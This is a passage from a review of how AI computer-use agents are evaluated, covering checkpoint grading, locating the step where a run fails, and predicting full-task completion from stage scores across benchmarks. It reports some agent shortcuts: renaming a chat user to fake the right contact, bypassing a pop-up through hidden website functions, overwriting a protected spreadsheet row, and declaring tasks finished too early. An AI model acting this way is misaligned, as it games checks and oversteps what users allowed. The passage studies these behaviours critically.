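The task designers also decide in advance what kind of evidence each task needs. If the order of operations matters, the grader checks the tool calls. If several routes are valid, it checks the final state and rejects unrelated changes. For other tasks, model judges assess behaviour, such as whether the agent asked a necessary question. This seems better than using one rule for every task.

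They tested 14 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5. The average scores on the five kinds of tool-use task were:

| Kind of task | Number of tasks | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping track of people, items and states mentioned earlier | 73 | 87.3% |
| Handling corrections and changes of intent | 117 | 81.0% |
| Choosing the right tool and its inputs | 377 | 72.1% |
| Planning steps that depend on each other | 249 | 70.3% |
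| Recognising limits and recovering from errors | 224 | 70.1% |

The models failed about 30% of the tasks on dependent steps, even with no screen to operate. None of the seven models the paper examines in detail reached 80% on them. So recent models still have trouble with planning, or something close to it.

The 17-point gap between tracking and planning scores is weaker evidence than it appears because the scores come from different tasks, which the researchers did not match for difficulty. Planning tasks also require correct inputs, so an agent that does everything in the right order but sends a message to the wrong contact still fails, which lowers its planning score. The tasks are short, too. The agent has at most 15 steps and, for tool-use tasks, chooses from 15 tools, whereas a plan in *OSWORLD 2.0* may have to remain workable over hundreds of tool calls.

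Other parts of the benchmark separate the choice of a resource from what the agent does with it. In one set of 200 tasks, the agent must load the right written procedure before using any other tool. Gemini 3.6 Flash did so on 98.5% of them but completed only 68.5%, so on about 60 tasks it chose correctly and still failed. In another set, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash both chose the right specialist agent 83.1% of the time, so a checkpoint for that choice alone would score them equally. Claude Opus 5 met the full requirements on 59.6% of those tasks and Gemini 3.6 Flash on 51.7%.

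*MobileRAG* (Loo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gap with real phone interfaces. Its agent uses a search tool to find the right application, and with GPT-4o it chose correctly on all 80 tasks. It met 91.2% of the subgoals and completed 80% of the tasks, so none of its 16 failures came from choosing the wrong application. The agent's developers would therefore learn almost nothing from a checkpoint for opening the right application. Only 20 of the tasks involved several applications, however, so the result is weaker evidence about multi-app workflows.

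### Scoring the plan and the action separately

If the agent writes down its plan, a grader can assess the plan directly. Cai, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, do this for individual steps on a screen. They check whether the agent's stated next move is correct, whether its action is correct, and whether the action matches the stated move. In one example, the agent writes that it will swipe down and then swipes up.

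An ordinary checkpoint depends only on the action, so an agent fails if its correct plan leads to a wrong action, and it can pass if a wrong plan happens to lead to a correct one. In a 9-billion-parameter model before the new training, the action didn't match the stated plan on 16.3% of the steps that the researchers could check.

Cai and colleagues then stopped penalising correct plans for wrong actions in training, and taught the model the right actions for those plans. The model completed 80 of the 116 tasks on AndroidWorld, a phone benchmark, up from 70. A simpler version that corrected wrong actions without checking the plan completed only 71. This suggests that a fair number of failed runs contained good plans, and that treating every failure as a planning failure would have wasted those plans.

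Over a whole task, the link between the written plan and the result is looser. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had a model judge rate plans from 0 to 3 on 134 simulated household tasks. The ratings barely predicted success, with correlations no stronger than 0.181. Most average ratings were above 2.4, which leaves little room for a correlation to show, and the judge may have been poor at recognising a good plan. A developer using such a score would face the same problems.

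Agents also often ignored their own plans. When DeepSeek-V4 wrote a plan and then acted freely, it kept to the plan in 27.4% of runs and succeeded in 48.0%. At least a fifth of its runs therefore succeeded after departing from the plan. The exact share is uncertain because the judgments of the program that checked the runs agreed only weakly with those of human annotators, who agreed just as weakly with each other.

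Giving an agent a checkpoint for each planned step can produce a higher score for a setup that succeeds on fewer tasks. In one setup, DeepSeek-V4 revised its plan as it went, finished every planned step on every task and succeeded on 63% of tasks. In another, it divided the task into a larger set of subgoals for separate workers. It finished the whole plan on only 37% of tasks but succeeded on 84%. The first setup finished more of its plans partly because an agent that keeps rewriting its plan can always finish it.

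*What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) instructs one of its judges to count any omitted step as a failure to follow the plan, "regardless of the effect on final output completeness or quality". The judge uses the agent's own plan, so the score doesn't reward resemblance to the task author's. But an agent that planned to open the bank account and then used the emailed statement instead would probably lose credit for a sensible decision, unless it wrote a revised plan.

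Giving an agent a good plan is a better test of whether planning limits its performance. When Aghzal and colleagues gave models the human plans, GPT-5-nano completed 36.4% of tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 29.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 17.3%. For these models, most failures remained even with human plans. All three are small models from 2025, and GPT-5-nano also judged the results. Stronger models make fewer mistakes on the screen, so planning could account for a larger share of their remaining failures.

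A developer could run the same test on the expense claim. The agent would attempt a set of claims with only the user's request, then the same set with a written plan that includes checking the inbox again before submitting. If the agent then gets the amounts right, its original plan was missing a step. If it opens the new email but still enters the old amount, a better plan won't help, because the agent is failing either to carry the information across or to use the form correctly.

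## Where agents fail in long tasks across applications

When an agent submits an expense claim with the old amount, the checkpoints show a developer what is wrong with the claim, but not which step caused the error. To find that step, the developer can start from the first missed checkpoint, look for a pattern in the missed checkpoints, or read the trajectory. Reading the trajectory takes much longer, but the other two methods often lead to the wrong step.

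### From a missed checkpoint to a mistake

In the expense example, the agent typed a figure that was correct at the time, then went wrong by submitting the form without checking the inbox again. The first missed checkpoint on the list is the one for the correct amount, which wrongly suggests that the agent typed the wrong figure. A grader that reads only the final state doesn't record when each condition became true or false, so the first missed checkpoint on the list may not show where the agent first went wrong.

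*CUADebug* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case from a real run. The agent had to add up monthly sales in a spreadsheet and draw a line chart. At step 21, it took the selected chart type to be "Points and Lines", although the screen showed "Points Only". It continued through the chart wizard and produced a chart with no lines. A developer looking at the finished chart might conclude that the agent can't draw a line chart, when it had misread one dialog box.

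A developer may also want to find more than one point in a failed run. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) distinguishes the start of a failure from its later effects, the point after which the agent can't recover, and the step that commits it to the outcome. In the expense run, the failure starts some time after the second email arrives, and submitting the form commits the agent to the old amount. The agent can then recover only if the portal lets users withdraw a claim.

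*TRAJDEBUG* (2026) defines the "critical error step" as the earliest step that contains a decisive error. An error is decisive if replacing that step's action with a correct one, and continuing correctly from there, would have turned failure into success. This definition works well for the chart, but it is harder to apply when the agent's mistake is an omission. The expense agent could have opened the inbox at any time between the email's arrival and the submission, so no single step is clearly the wrong one.

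Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, use a narrower definition, in which a step is an error only if the agent commits to a decision that was wrong given the evidence it had at the time and that leads away from any path to a solution. By this definition, the expense agent's mistake is probably submitting the claim. If no notification of the new email had appeared on the screen, the submission might not count as a mistake, even though the claim is wrong. In about 43% of the failed runs they studied, the failure built up gradually, with no single turning point.

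Patterns among missed checkpoints can help, but counting them can mislead because one mistake can cause several misses. If the message to the manager also has to state the amount, the expense agent misses two checkpoints because of one mistake. Rahman and colleagues found the same problem when model judges classified 6,967 mistakes in software and command-line runs. Faulty actions, such as invalid commands and pointless repetition, made up 45% of the mistakes, but only 35% of these were new errors, and the rest followed from earlier ones. Among reasoning mistakes, 69% were new. On the command-line tasks, 58.1% of the steps that followed a wrong step were also wrong, compared with 5.3% of those that followed a correct one. A developer who starts with the most common type of mistake will therefore often be working on the result of an earlier error.

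Comparing repeated runs of the same task can reveal more. Chong, Abichandani and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose*, have a model judge check every subgoal several times. If $z_j$ is the share of times the judge says that the agent met subgoal $j$, and there are $n$ subgoals, the variance of the run's progress score is

$$\text{variance} = \frac{\sum_j z_j(1-z_j)}{n^2}$$

Suppose the judge gives the same answer every time on five of the six expense subgoals, but marks the sixth as met in only three of five checks. The variance is 0.6 × 0.4 / 36, or about 0.007. All of it comes from the judge, because the run being judged is the same each time. If the judge is consistent but the agent meets the subgoal in some runs and misses it in others, the inconsistency comes from the agent. An automatic tool then searches these inconsistencies for common errors. Chong and colleagues changed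 their agents to address the errors it found, and scores rose by 8–10% at best.

For the expense claim, a developer could compare a run in which the agent reopened the inbox with one in which it didn't, and the cause would be obvious. But an agent that never reopens the inbox makes the same mistake every time, so comparing its runs would reveal no inconsistency.

### How accurately automatic methods find the mistake

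A person may need hours to read a run with hundreds of steps, so several research groups have tested whether a model can find the mistake instead. Zhang and colleagues collected 204 failed runs, including 55 multi-app workflows, from the original OSWorld, a desktop benchmark with much shorter tasks. Two people separately marked the step where each failure began and chose the same step in 85.8% of runs. Both could see a program's suggested answer, which may have increased their agreement.

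They then tested two automatic methods on the 144 runs by Claude 4.5 Sonnet. In the simpler method, a model reads the whole record of a run at once. In the other, the model chooses which steps to inspect and compares the screenshots from before and after each one. The table gives the range of results for these methods alongside the results for the six general-purpose models that Rahman and colleagues tested.

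| Study | Kind of run | Exact step | Near miss allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Desktop applications | 21–29% | 35–48% within two steps |
| Rahman and colleagues | Software repair | 7–27% | 17–49% within three steps |
| Rahman and colleagues | Command line | 23–32% | 40–54% within three steps |

The desktop results are the most relevant to office work, because 47 of those 144 runs were multi-app workflows. Zhang and colleagues don't report a separate accuracy for them. Accuracy would probably be even lower on *OSWORLD 2.0*, where runs often take hundreds of steps, since Rahman and colleagues found larger errors on longer runs. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) covers 170 failed runs from 11 settings, including web and file tasks. Its method was on average 75% better than earlier ones at finding the critical step, but this is a relative improvement, so its accuracy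 could still be low.

Early mistakes are especially hard to find. *TrajAudit* (2026) reports that its method for coding agents found the right step in 54–57% of runs when the mistake was near the middle of the run, but in 19–26% when it was in the first fifth. The method often flagged a later step, where a flawed plan first showed up in the code. Developers can make the same error if they assume the agent went wrong at the first checkpoint it missed.

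Still, a diagnosis can be useful even when it names the wrong step. Zhang and colleagues restarted the 144 failed runs just before the mistake and gave the agent different kinds of help. It completed 13.9% of the tasks with only a history of its earlier actions, 28.5% with an automatic diagnosis and 31.9% with a human one. The automatic diagnosis was nearly as helpful as the human one, although it named the exact step less than a third of the time. However, the prompts also differed in format, and the runs with the automatic diagnosis restarted from the step it named, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the diagnosis's quality.

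The same experiment suggests that a failed run can have more than one root cause. With the human diagnosis, the agent corrected its original mistake in 75 runs but completed only 46 tasks, so in at least 29 runs correcting that mistake wasn't enough.

Newer models may do better than these results suggest. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model on mistakes that people had marked, and it located failures better than the much larger models in their comparison.

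### Ten kinds of difficulty in OSWORLD 2.0

Researchers can ask what kind of difficulty stopped the agent instead of looking for a single wrong step. *OSWORLD 2.0* tags each task with one or more of ten difficulties. The last two columns give the average partial scores on tasks with each tag.

| Difficulty | What the agent has to do | Tasks | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-source reasoning | Reconcile facts from separate emails, files or sites | 46 | 52.9% | 52.4% |
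| Visual-spatial precision | Place or measure things exactly | 45 | 43.9% | 51.2% |
| Implicit-state inference | Find needed information that the request doesn't mention | 43 | 50.4% | 47.3% |
| Multi-item state tracking | Keep many rows or records correct | 43 | 52.5% | 50.6% |
| Conflict disambiguation | Decide which of several conflicting sources to trust | 39 | 48.0% | 51.4% |
| Multimodal editing | Edit images, video, audio or 3D models | 30 | 44.0% | 47.0% |
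| Tutorial following | Adapt a guide, video or earlier example | 22 | 43.2% | 37.5% |
| Dynamic environment | Change plans when new information arrives | 10 | 45.1% | 46.2% |
| Streaming interaction | Act on a screen that keeps moving | 6 | 36.1% | 57.8% |
| Proactive interaction | Notice a gap and ask the user | 6 | 52.0% | 43.1% |

These scores are a poor guide to which difficulties cause failures. A task can have several tags, so one lost checkpoint lowers the average for all of them. The agent may also have lost points before it reached the difficulty, or avoided the difficulty altogether. GPT-5.5's best score was on streaming interaction, but those six tasks include the dinosaur game, which it passed with a script, and a hotel booking with a moving pop-up, which it completed by calling the website's hidden functions. Neither run is good evidence that it can react to a moving screen.

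The researchers therefore read the runs of Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and MiniMax M3 and gave each run one of three labels for every difficulty its task was tagged with:

- **Handled** means that the agent reached the difficulty and dealt with it, possibly by a reasonable workaround.
- **Blocked** means that it reached the difficulty and failed because of it.
- **Untested** means that it never reached the difficulty, failed for an unrelated reason or took a shortcut past it.

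The labels can differ sharply from the scores. In the visa task, Opus 4.7 lost points because of a grading fault, but it noticed the missing money and asked the user about it, so the run is labeled Handled for proactive interaction. In another task, MiniMax M3 identified the right job applicants but delivered only one of the expected CVs. That run is labeled Blocked for multi-item tracking, although it would have passed a checkpoint for identifying the applicants.

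The natural measure of how well agents cope with a difficulty is the number of Handled runs divided by the total number of Handled and Blocked runs. This leaves out Untested runs because they provide no evidence either way. Labelling a run Blocked still requires someone to judge why it failed, which proved very difficult in the studies of single mistakes.

*OSWORLD 2.0* concludes that agents are weakest when they have to recover or keep track of hidden or changing information. It lists implicit-state inference, multi-item tracking, conflict disambiguation and dynamic environments as the lowest-scoring difficulties. Its scores don't support this ranking. Opus 4.7 did better on implicit-state inference and multi-item tracking than on most of the other difficulties. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each fully completed three of the ten dynamic tasks, about twice their overall completion rates, although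 ten tasks is a very small sample.

The conclusion could still be right, because the labels are better evidence than the scores. But the paper shows the label counts only in a bar chart, and its text refers to scores. The strongest support for the conclusion comes from the paper's descriptions of individual runs.

### What went wrong in the runs

In one of these tasks, the agent plays an accountant who has to fill in a purchase-order form. A manager has posted the rules in a chat channel, and more messages arrive while the agent is working. One makes an exception for a camera, and another raises the hardware limit from $1,000 to $2,000 and changes the approved supplier. An agent that reads the channel only at the start will produce the wrong form, even if it does everything else correctly.

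The three models failed this task in different ways. Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact but missed a late approval for Salesforce software. MiniMax M3 missed the same approval, listed rejected purchases and altered a row it was supposed to leave alone. GPT-5.5 edited the file's underlying code and overwrote the protected row instead of adding the approved purchases below it. All three runs would fail a single checkpoint for a correct form, but a reminder to check the chat would not stop GPT-5.5 from overwriting the row.

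Models differ more clearly in whether they ask for help. In the visa task, weaker agents submitted incomplete applications instead of asking for the missing financial evidence. Opus 4.7 even questioned the replacement certificate it received, because the account number and dates were the same as on the original.

The paper also labels each run's behaviour more generally. The table shows how many of each model's 108 runs included some of the main problems.

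| Behaviour | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Final result plausible but not exactly right | 84% | 85% |
| Stopped or declared the task done too early | 80% | 83% |
| Repeated retries without making progress | 91% | 56% |
| Lost track of the goal or a constraint | 54% | 48% |
| Misread the screen or used it unreliably | 46% | 20% |
| Ran short of steps or time | 24% | 1% |
| Possible mismatch with the grader or environment | 40% | 43% |

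GPT-5.5 assigned these labels, including those for its own runs, and people then checked them. The labels overlap and don't identify the cause of a failure, but the high rate of early stopping supports the paper's argument that agents skip verification. Checking a claim before submitting it usually takes much less work than preparing it, so skipped verification may be one of the easier failures to reduce.

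According to the paper, agents also rarely fail because of basic clicking or coding. That seems right for GPT-5.5, which worked mainly through code and files, but it understates the problems of Opus 4.7, which had trouble with the screen in nearly half of its runs. Some of the failures may not be the agents' fault. In about two fifths of the runs, the annotators saw a plausible mismatch between the state the agent had produced and the state the environment or grader recorded. A developer should rule out such a mismatch before trying to fix the agent.

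The researchers divided the runs into windows of five steps and classified the activity in each to see how agents spent their effort. Agents spent 9.8% of their effort on verification. Every model spent less than 7% on recovering from mistakes and repairing them. Opus 4.7 spent under 2% on recovery and about 3% on repair, while GPT-5.5 spent about 3% on each.

These agents left most of their tasks unfinished, so the low figure more likely means that they didn't notice or act on their mistakes than that they had few to repair. The results of Rahman and colleagues suggest that feedback from the software matters a great deal. Agents doing software repair overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time, because a failing test or an error message exposed the problem. On command-line tasks, agents usually noticed the mistake but solved only 19% of the tasks.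 Rahman and colleagues treat this contrast as tentative. Office software probably gives even less help with a wrong figure, since an expense portal will accept any correctly formatted amount.

### One reimbursement claim, step by step

The reimbursement run that scored 0.76 shows how hard it can be to trace lost points to a mistake. The agent, apparently Opus 4.7, worked through the claim as follows:

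- **Step 9:** It read the reimbursement policy, which gives an account code for each type of expense and explains what to attach.
- **Steps 97 and 102:** It opened two accommodation receipts, one for San Diego and one for Menlo Park. The Menlo Park receipt lists $1,846.00 for four nights, a $260.61 service fee and $247.38 in tax, so the agent had to pick out the total of $2,353.99.
- **Step 139:** It found the employee number and cost centre in an earlier report.
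- **Step 249:** It compared the receipts with the bank charges.
- **Step 274:** It wrote and ran a script that put screenshots of the evidence into three documents.
- **Step 290:** It began filling in the new expense report.
- **Step 492:** It submitted the report, with five expense lines and the three documents attached.

The agent did most of the difficult work, including several things the instructions did not state explicitly, but lost points for the daily-allowance location and the missing images.

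The missing images affected grading only in the submitted report, but the agent had built those documents more than 200 steps earlier. It may have failed to take a screenshot before step 274, or taken it and left it out of the script. A developer could check the agent's saved files for the missing images. If they are there, the mistake was in the script. Either way, the agent had about 200 steps to open the documents and notice that images were missing.

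The location error has more possible causes. The agent could have misread the policy, confused the two stays, forgotten the right location by the time it reached the form, or chosen the wrong item from a menu. The paper plausibly attributes both errors to details that "drift" over a long run, but a final score can't show whether the agent forgot a detail or misread it.

A restart like those of Zhang and colleagues would be a better test. The developer could return the agent to step 290 and give it a short note of the correct locations. If it makes the same error with the note, the problem is in how it operates the form. If it fills in the form correctly, the problem is in reading or remembering the information, and a second restart with only the policy and the receipts open would help to show which.

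The run also shows why a task's score shouldn't count towards all of its tags. The full task can include a new email during the work and an inconsistency that the agent should raise with the user, but the published steps show neither the email nor a question. The 0.76 is therefore good evidence of how well this agent combines sources and finds unstated details, but very little evidence of whether it notices new information or asks for help.

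### Which older failures remain

Xu and colleagues described several surprising failures by older agents in their simulated software company. In one task, the agent asked a colleague, Alex, whom it should introduce itself to next. Alex suggested Chen Xinyi on the frontend team, but the agent treated the task as finished without ever contacting Chen.

In one case, an agent couldn't find the person it needed to question on the company chat, so it renamed another user to match. A checkpoint that requires only a message to someone with the right name could then pass. The agent would miss its first checkpoint only later, when it lacked the answer to its question, and a developer might look for the fault in the wrong part of the run. In a much simpler failure, an agent that read web pages as text couldn't close a welcome pop-up on the shared drive, which blocked many tasks.

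Pop-ups are mostly no longer a problem for agents. In the hotel-booking task, Opus 4.7 got past a pop-up that moved around the screen, although other attempts failed because the button had moved by the time the agent clicked. Agents also have less trouble switching between applications than Deng and colleagues saw in 2024, since an agent can now carry a claim through five of them.

Agents still stop too early. The agent that ignored Alex's suggestion and the ones that missed the late approval in the purchase-order task all treated their work as finished when they still had to act on a colleague's message. Agents also still invent shortcuts when they get stuck, and they are now skilled enough to make them work. Renaming a user was a crude trick that didn't get the agent its answer, whereas GPT-5.5 used hidden function calls to reach the right checkout page.

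The behaviour labels describe models from June 2026. Agents have improved a lot since then and probably have fewer of these problems now, but the 30% failure rate on limits and error recovery in *MobilePA-Bench* suggests that some remain.

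## Whether checkpoint results predict full completion

Once a developer has reduced an agent's most common mistakes, they need to know how often it will finish a whole task. They can measure this by running whole tasks, but a single run can take hundreds of steps. Testing the parts separately and combining the results would take less work, but this only works if the parts behave the same way in a whole run.

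### The product rule

Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, start from a coding agent that has to make four repairs. It succeeds at each repair 80% of the time when it attempts that repair alone. If the repairs are no harder in a single run, the chance that it completes all four is

$$0.8^4 \approx 0.41$$

More generally, let $q_i$ be the agent's chance of passing stage $i$ when the earlier stages are already complete. The predicted completion rate for $n$ stages is

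$$P_{\text{expected}} = q_1 \times q_2 \times \dots \times q_n$$

An agent that does each part fairly well can therefore fail most whole tasks. Improvements also compound, so raising the success rate of each stage from 80% to 90% would raise the completion rate from 41% to 66%.

The rule assumes that the task has only one path, with every stage required, that the separate tests measure how well the agent would do at each stage of a full run, and that the agent can't recover from a failed stage. Office work can violate all three assumptions.

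If a task can be completed in more than one way, an agent can fail a stage and still finish. In the expense example, an agent that can't open the bank account can confirm the charge from the emailed statement. The product rule counts that claim as lost, so its prediction is too low.

Testing each stage separately can also give the wrong success rate for a stage. An agent that reaches the expense form after 200 steps has a long history to keep track of and may have saved a wrong figure. It could be much less likely to fill in the form correctly than when it starts fresh, which makes the prediction too high. Averaging the rates over different tasks can make the prediction too low. Suppose an agent passes all four stages on half of its tasks, and passes each stage 60% of the time on the other half. Its average is 80% per stage, which predicts that it will complete 41% of the tasks, but it completes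 56%.

Recovering from mistakes also raises the completion rate. If the agent notices half of its failed stages and succeeds on 80% of its second attempts, its success rate per stage rises from 80% to 88%, and its completion rate from 41% to 60%. But an agent can notice a mistake and still fail to fix it. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a reimbursement task that runs through three web applications. Claude Opus 4.6 noticed that it had dated a bill 19 March instead of 20 March and opened the bill to correct it, but never confirmed the change. The date was still wrong at the end, and the run scored 0.80.

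### Why an average partial score can't be converted

Most benchmarks publish an average partial score instead of testing stages separately. The product rule doesn't work with this average, because it isn't the chance of passing each checkpoint. In the June results for *OSWORLD 2.0*, Claude Opus 4.8 had a partial score of 54.8% and completed 20.6% of tasks. Applied to that partial score, the product rule would give the agent almost no chance of completing a task with 27.25 checkpoints, the benchmark's average.

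Suppose that every task had 27.25 checkpoints, all independent and equally likely to pass. To complete 20.6% of tasks, the agent would need to pass each checkpoint with a probability of

$$p = 0.206^{1/27.25} \approx 0.94$$

Its partial score would then be about 94%. Starting from the actual partial score gives a completion rate of

$$0.548^{27.25} \approx 0.00000008$$

or about one task in 13 million. In fact, the agent completed about 22 of the 108.

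Passed checkpoints must therefore cluster within tasks, as they did on the Legal Agent Benchmark. GPT-5.5, for example, scored zero on about a fifth of its tasks, although its average score was close to 0.5. If its checkpoints had been independent, nearly every run would have scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

This calculation ignores that tasks have different numbers of checkpoints, and that some checkpoints are easier or carry more weight than others. But differences in number and weight are very unlikely to explain such a large mismatch. At 54.8% per checkpoint, a completion rate of 20.6% would require tasks with only two or three checkpoints each.

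Clustering has at least two causes. Some tasks are easier for an agent than others, so it passes most of their checkpoints. A single mistake can also fail several checkpoints. In another task from *SaaS-Bench*, Opus 4.6 had to create a company as a customer in an accounting application, but it created an individual with the company's name attached. It then linked the invoices and the payment to that record. The grader couldn't find the company, so it failed the customer check and four later ones. The agent lost ten of the task's 33 points because of this mistake, though the customer check was worth only one.

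*SaaS-Bench* uses the product rule to explain its low completion rates. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest checkpoint score, 43.9%, but completed only 3.8% of the 106 tasks, nearly all of which are multi-app workflows. The paper calls near-zero completion a "mathematical inevitability" for tasks with 10 to 20 checkpoints. The general point is right, but the results don't fit the assumption that checkpoints are independent. Under that assumption, an agent with a 43.9% chance of passing each checkpoint would complete a ten-checkpoint task about once in 3,800 attempts, but Opus 4.7 completed four of 106 tasks. Those four may have had fewer checkpoints, and the accounting example shows that checkpoints within a task can depend heavily on each other.

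An agent with a partial score of 54.8% could have any completion rate from zero to 54.8%. At the upper end, it would complete 54.8% of its tasks and score zero on the rest.

The relationship between subtask and full-task completion for one agent can fail to predict full completion for another. In *HealthAdminBench* (2026), a benchmark of healthcare administration, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 89.7% of subtasks and completed 51.9% of tasks when it had guidance on the portals and a text description of each page. The product rule gives that completion rate for tasks with about six subtasks. When the same model worked from screenshots, it passed 78.4% of subtasks. For six subtasks, the rule would then predict a completion rate of 23%, but the model completed 36.3% of tasks.

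The relationship between checkpoint scores and full completion also varies by benchmark and type of work. In *FACET* (2026), which tests agents on command-line tasks, 20.94% of completed runs succeeded, almost the same rate as Opus 4.8's on *OSWORLD 2.0*. But the failures in *FACET* were concentrated just short of success, often with one wrong value or a missing secondary file. *WindowsWorld* (2026), a cross-application benchmark, reports that intermediate and final scores were closer together on technical work than on general productivity tasks.

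### Completion on longer tasks

Under the product rule, completion should fall as tasks get longer, because there are more stages at which to fail. *OSWORLD 2.0* groups its tasks by how long two annotators expected a skilled person to take:

| Expected human time | Tasks | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 24.0% | 20.0% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
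| 45–90 minutes | 21 | 19.0% | 19.0% | 14.3% | 9.5% |
| 90–137 minutes | 24 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| 137–163 minutes | 21 | 4.8% | 5.0% | 9.5% | 0% |
| Over 163 minutes | 17 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Completion falls as tasks get longer, but at first it falls less than the simplest version of the rule predicts. If longer tasks only had more stages of the same difficulty, doubling a task's length would square its completion rate. GPT-5.5 completed 24% of the shortest tasks, so by this rule it would complete about 6% of tasks twice as long. It completed 19% of the next group. Most of the fall comes on tasks longer than 137 minutes.

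One explanation is that many short tasks are hard for agents for reasons unrelated to length. Of the tasks that people would finish in under 30 minutes, only 11.1% were easy for agents, and agents averaged a partial score below 0.3 on 44.4%. A moving pop-up, like the one in the hotel-booking task, is easy for a person to handle but hard for an agent.

The groups are small, so the rates are uncertain. A model that completes 10% of the longest tasks on average would still have about a one-in-six chance of completing none of the 17. The expected times are also rough, because the annotators chose from broad ranges such as two to five hours. Newer models complete more tasks overall, so they may well finish some of the longest ones.

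### The horizon residual

Agents may fail more on longer tasks because there is more to do, or because each stage becomes harder late in a run. To separate the two, Peng and colleagues propose comparing the product rule's prediction with the completion rate in whole runs, using the same model, tools and software for both. They call the difference the horizon residual:

$$\Gamma_H = \ln \frac{P_{\text{expected}}}{P_{\text{observed}}}$$

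The residual is the natural logarithm of the predicted completion rate divided by the actual rate. It is zero if the prediction is right, positive if the agent completes fewer whole runs than predicted, and negative if it completes more. In the paper's example, the predicted completion rate for the four repairs is 41%, but the agent completes only 10% of whole runs. The residual is ln(0.41/0.10), or about 1.41 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), so the agent finishes about a quarter as often as predicted.

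If the whole runs are graded at the same stages, the residual can be divided among them. Let $r_i$ be the share of runs that pass stage $i$ among those that passed every earlier stage. Then

$$\Gamma_H = \sum_i \ln \frac{q_i}{r_i}$$

Peng and colleagues give possible values for the four terms. The third column below converts them into pass rates.

| Repair | Tested separately | In whole runs | Contribution |
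|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 65% | 0.2 |
| Second | 80% | 49% | 0.5 |
| Third | 80% | 44% | 0.6 |
| Fourth | 80% | 72% | 0.1 |

The cause of a failure at the third repair may lie earlier, as with a missed checkpoint, though a developer would probably look at the third repair first. An edit in the first repair could pass its own test and still break code that the third repair depends on. The agent could also have lost track of its goal, or its history could have grown too long to use well.

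Finding out why runs fail requires changing one thing at a time. Peng and colleagues report that, on a benchmark of very long software tasks, none of the 71 runs in which the agent's history was compressed midway succeeded, compared with 8.9% of the others. Compression may have removed something the agent needed, or it may have happened mostly in runs that were already going badly. Running the same tasks with and without compression, with everything else unchanged, would be a better test.

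The residual is also unreliable when completion is rare. Suppose the developer tests the four repairs in 50 whole runs. Five successes give a residual of 1.41, but one success gives 3.02, and with no successes the formula divides by zero. Even with five successes and 50 separate tests of each repair, the approximate 95% confidence interval is 0.5 to 2.3. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the whole runs. The agents completed none of the longest tasks in *OSWORLD 2.0*, so those results couldn't give a usable residual even if someone tested each stage separately.

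### Evidence from chained software tasks

The most detailed comparisons between separate and continuous work come from software development. The agent works in a single code repository throughout, so these tasks are not multi-app workflows. But as in an expense claim, later work builds on what the agent has already done.

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the real development history of seven projects into 98 milestones, each a set of related changes. Agents scored above 80% when they started every milestone from the correct version of the code, but the best score was 38.03% when they worked through the milestones in sequence on their own code. On one project, scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 93.2% to 21.1%.

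These are partial scores, so they can't be used directly in the product rule. Each score combines the share of required new behaviour that works with a penalty for breaking existing functions. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest rate of fully completed milestones in continuous work, at only 13.37%, while its score was 24.25%. Agents working continuously added new features at a fairly steady rate but kept breaking old ones. A function that breaks early and stays broken can lower the score at several later milestones, so part of the drop probably comes from counting the same mistake more than once.

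Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026), in *ChainSWE*, provide figures that are much closer to a horizon residual. They put 304 real bugs from 54 Python projects into 100 chains, usually of three bugs each. Agents tried each bug once with correct fixes already in place for the earlier bugs, and once with whatever changes they had made themselves. The averages cover seven models, each with three ways of managing its history:

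| | Correct earlier fixes | Agent's own earlier changes |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs fixed | 58.9% | 36.5% |
| Chains with every bug fixed | 20.0% | 17.0% |

The effect in the first row is large and grows along the chain. When the software summarised the agent's history, the success rate on the first bug was about the same in both conditions, but on the third it fell from 68.4% to 20.6%. The third bugs weren't harder in themselves, since agents did slightly better on them than on the first bugs when the earlier fixes were correct.

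The second row matters more for full completion, however, and its two figures differ only slightly. The product rule is quite accurate here, since three bugs at 58.9% each give a predicted completion rate of 20.4%, close to both figures. Taking 20.0% as the prediction gives a horizon residual of ln(20.0/17.0), or only 0.16 nats.

The two rows differ because most of the extra failures occur in chains that have already failed. If an agent gets the first bug wrong, its bad fix may cause it to fail the next two bugs as well, which lowers the share of bugs fixed but doesn't change the number of completed chains. In the configuration that kept the agent's full history, Jin and colleagues found 318 later failures on bugs that the same model had fixed from the correct state, but the number of completed chains fell only from 148 to 119 out of 700.

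Some of those 318 failures must also be due to chance, although Jin and colleagues attribute them all to the agents' earlier changes. An agent with a 60% chance of fixing a bug in either condition would succeed in the first and fail in the second 24% of the time. Repeated attempts at each bug would show how many failures the earlier changes caused. The researchers also selected the chains, keeping only those in which another model could fix more than half of the bugs from correct starting states.

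The problem in the study seems to lie mainly in the code the agent left behind, since keeping the agent's conversation from one bug to the next hardly changed the average (36.9% with it, 36.5% without). Among failures the researchers could trace to a single shared file, an earlier fix that did too little was about nine times as common a cause as one that changed too much.

If office work follows the same pattern, mistakes that carry forward will lower an agent's partial score much more than its completion rate. The accounting error in *SaaS-Bench* fits this prediction, because the wrong kind of customer had already ruled out full completion and the four later failures lowered only the partial score.

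### Starting from a clean checkpoint

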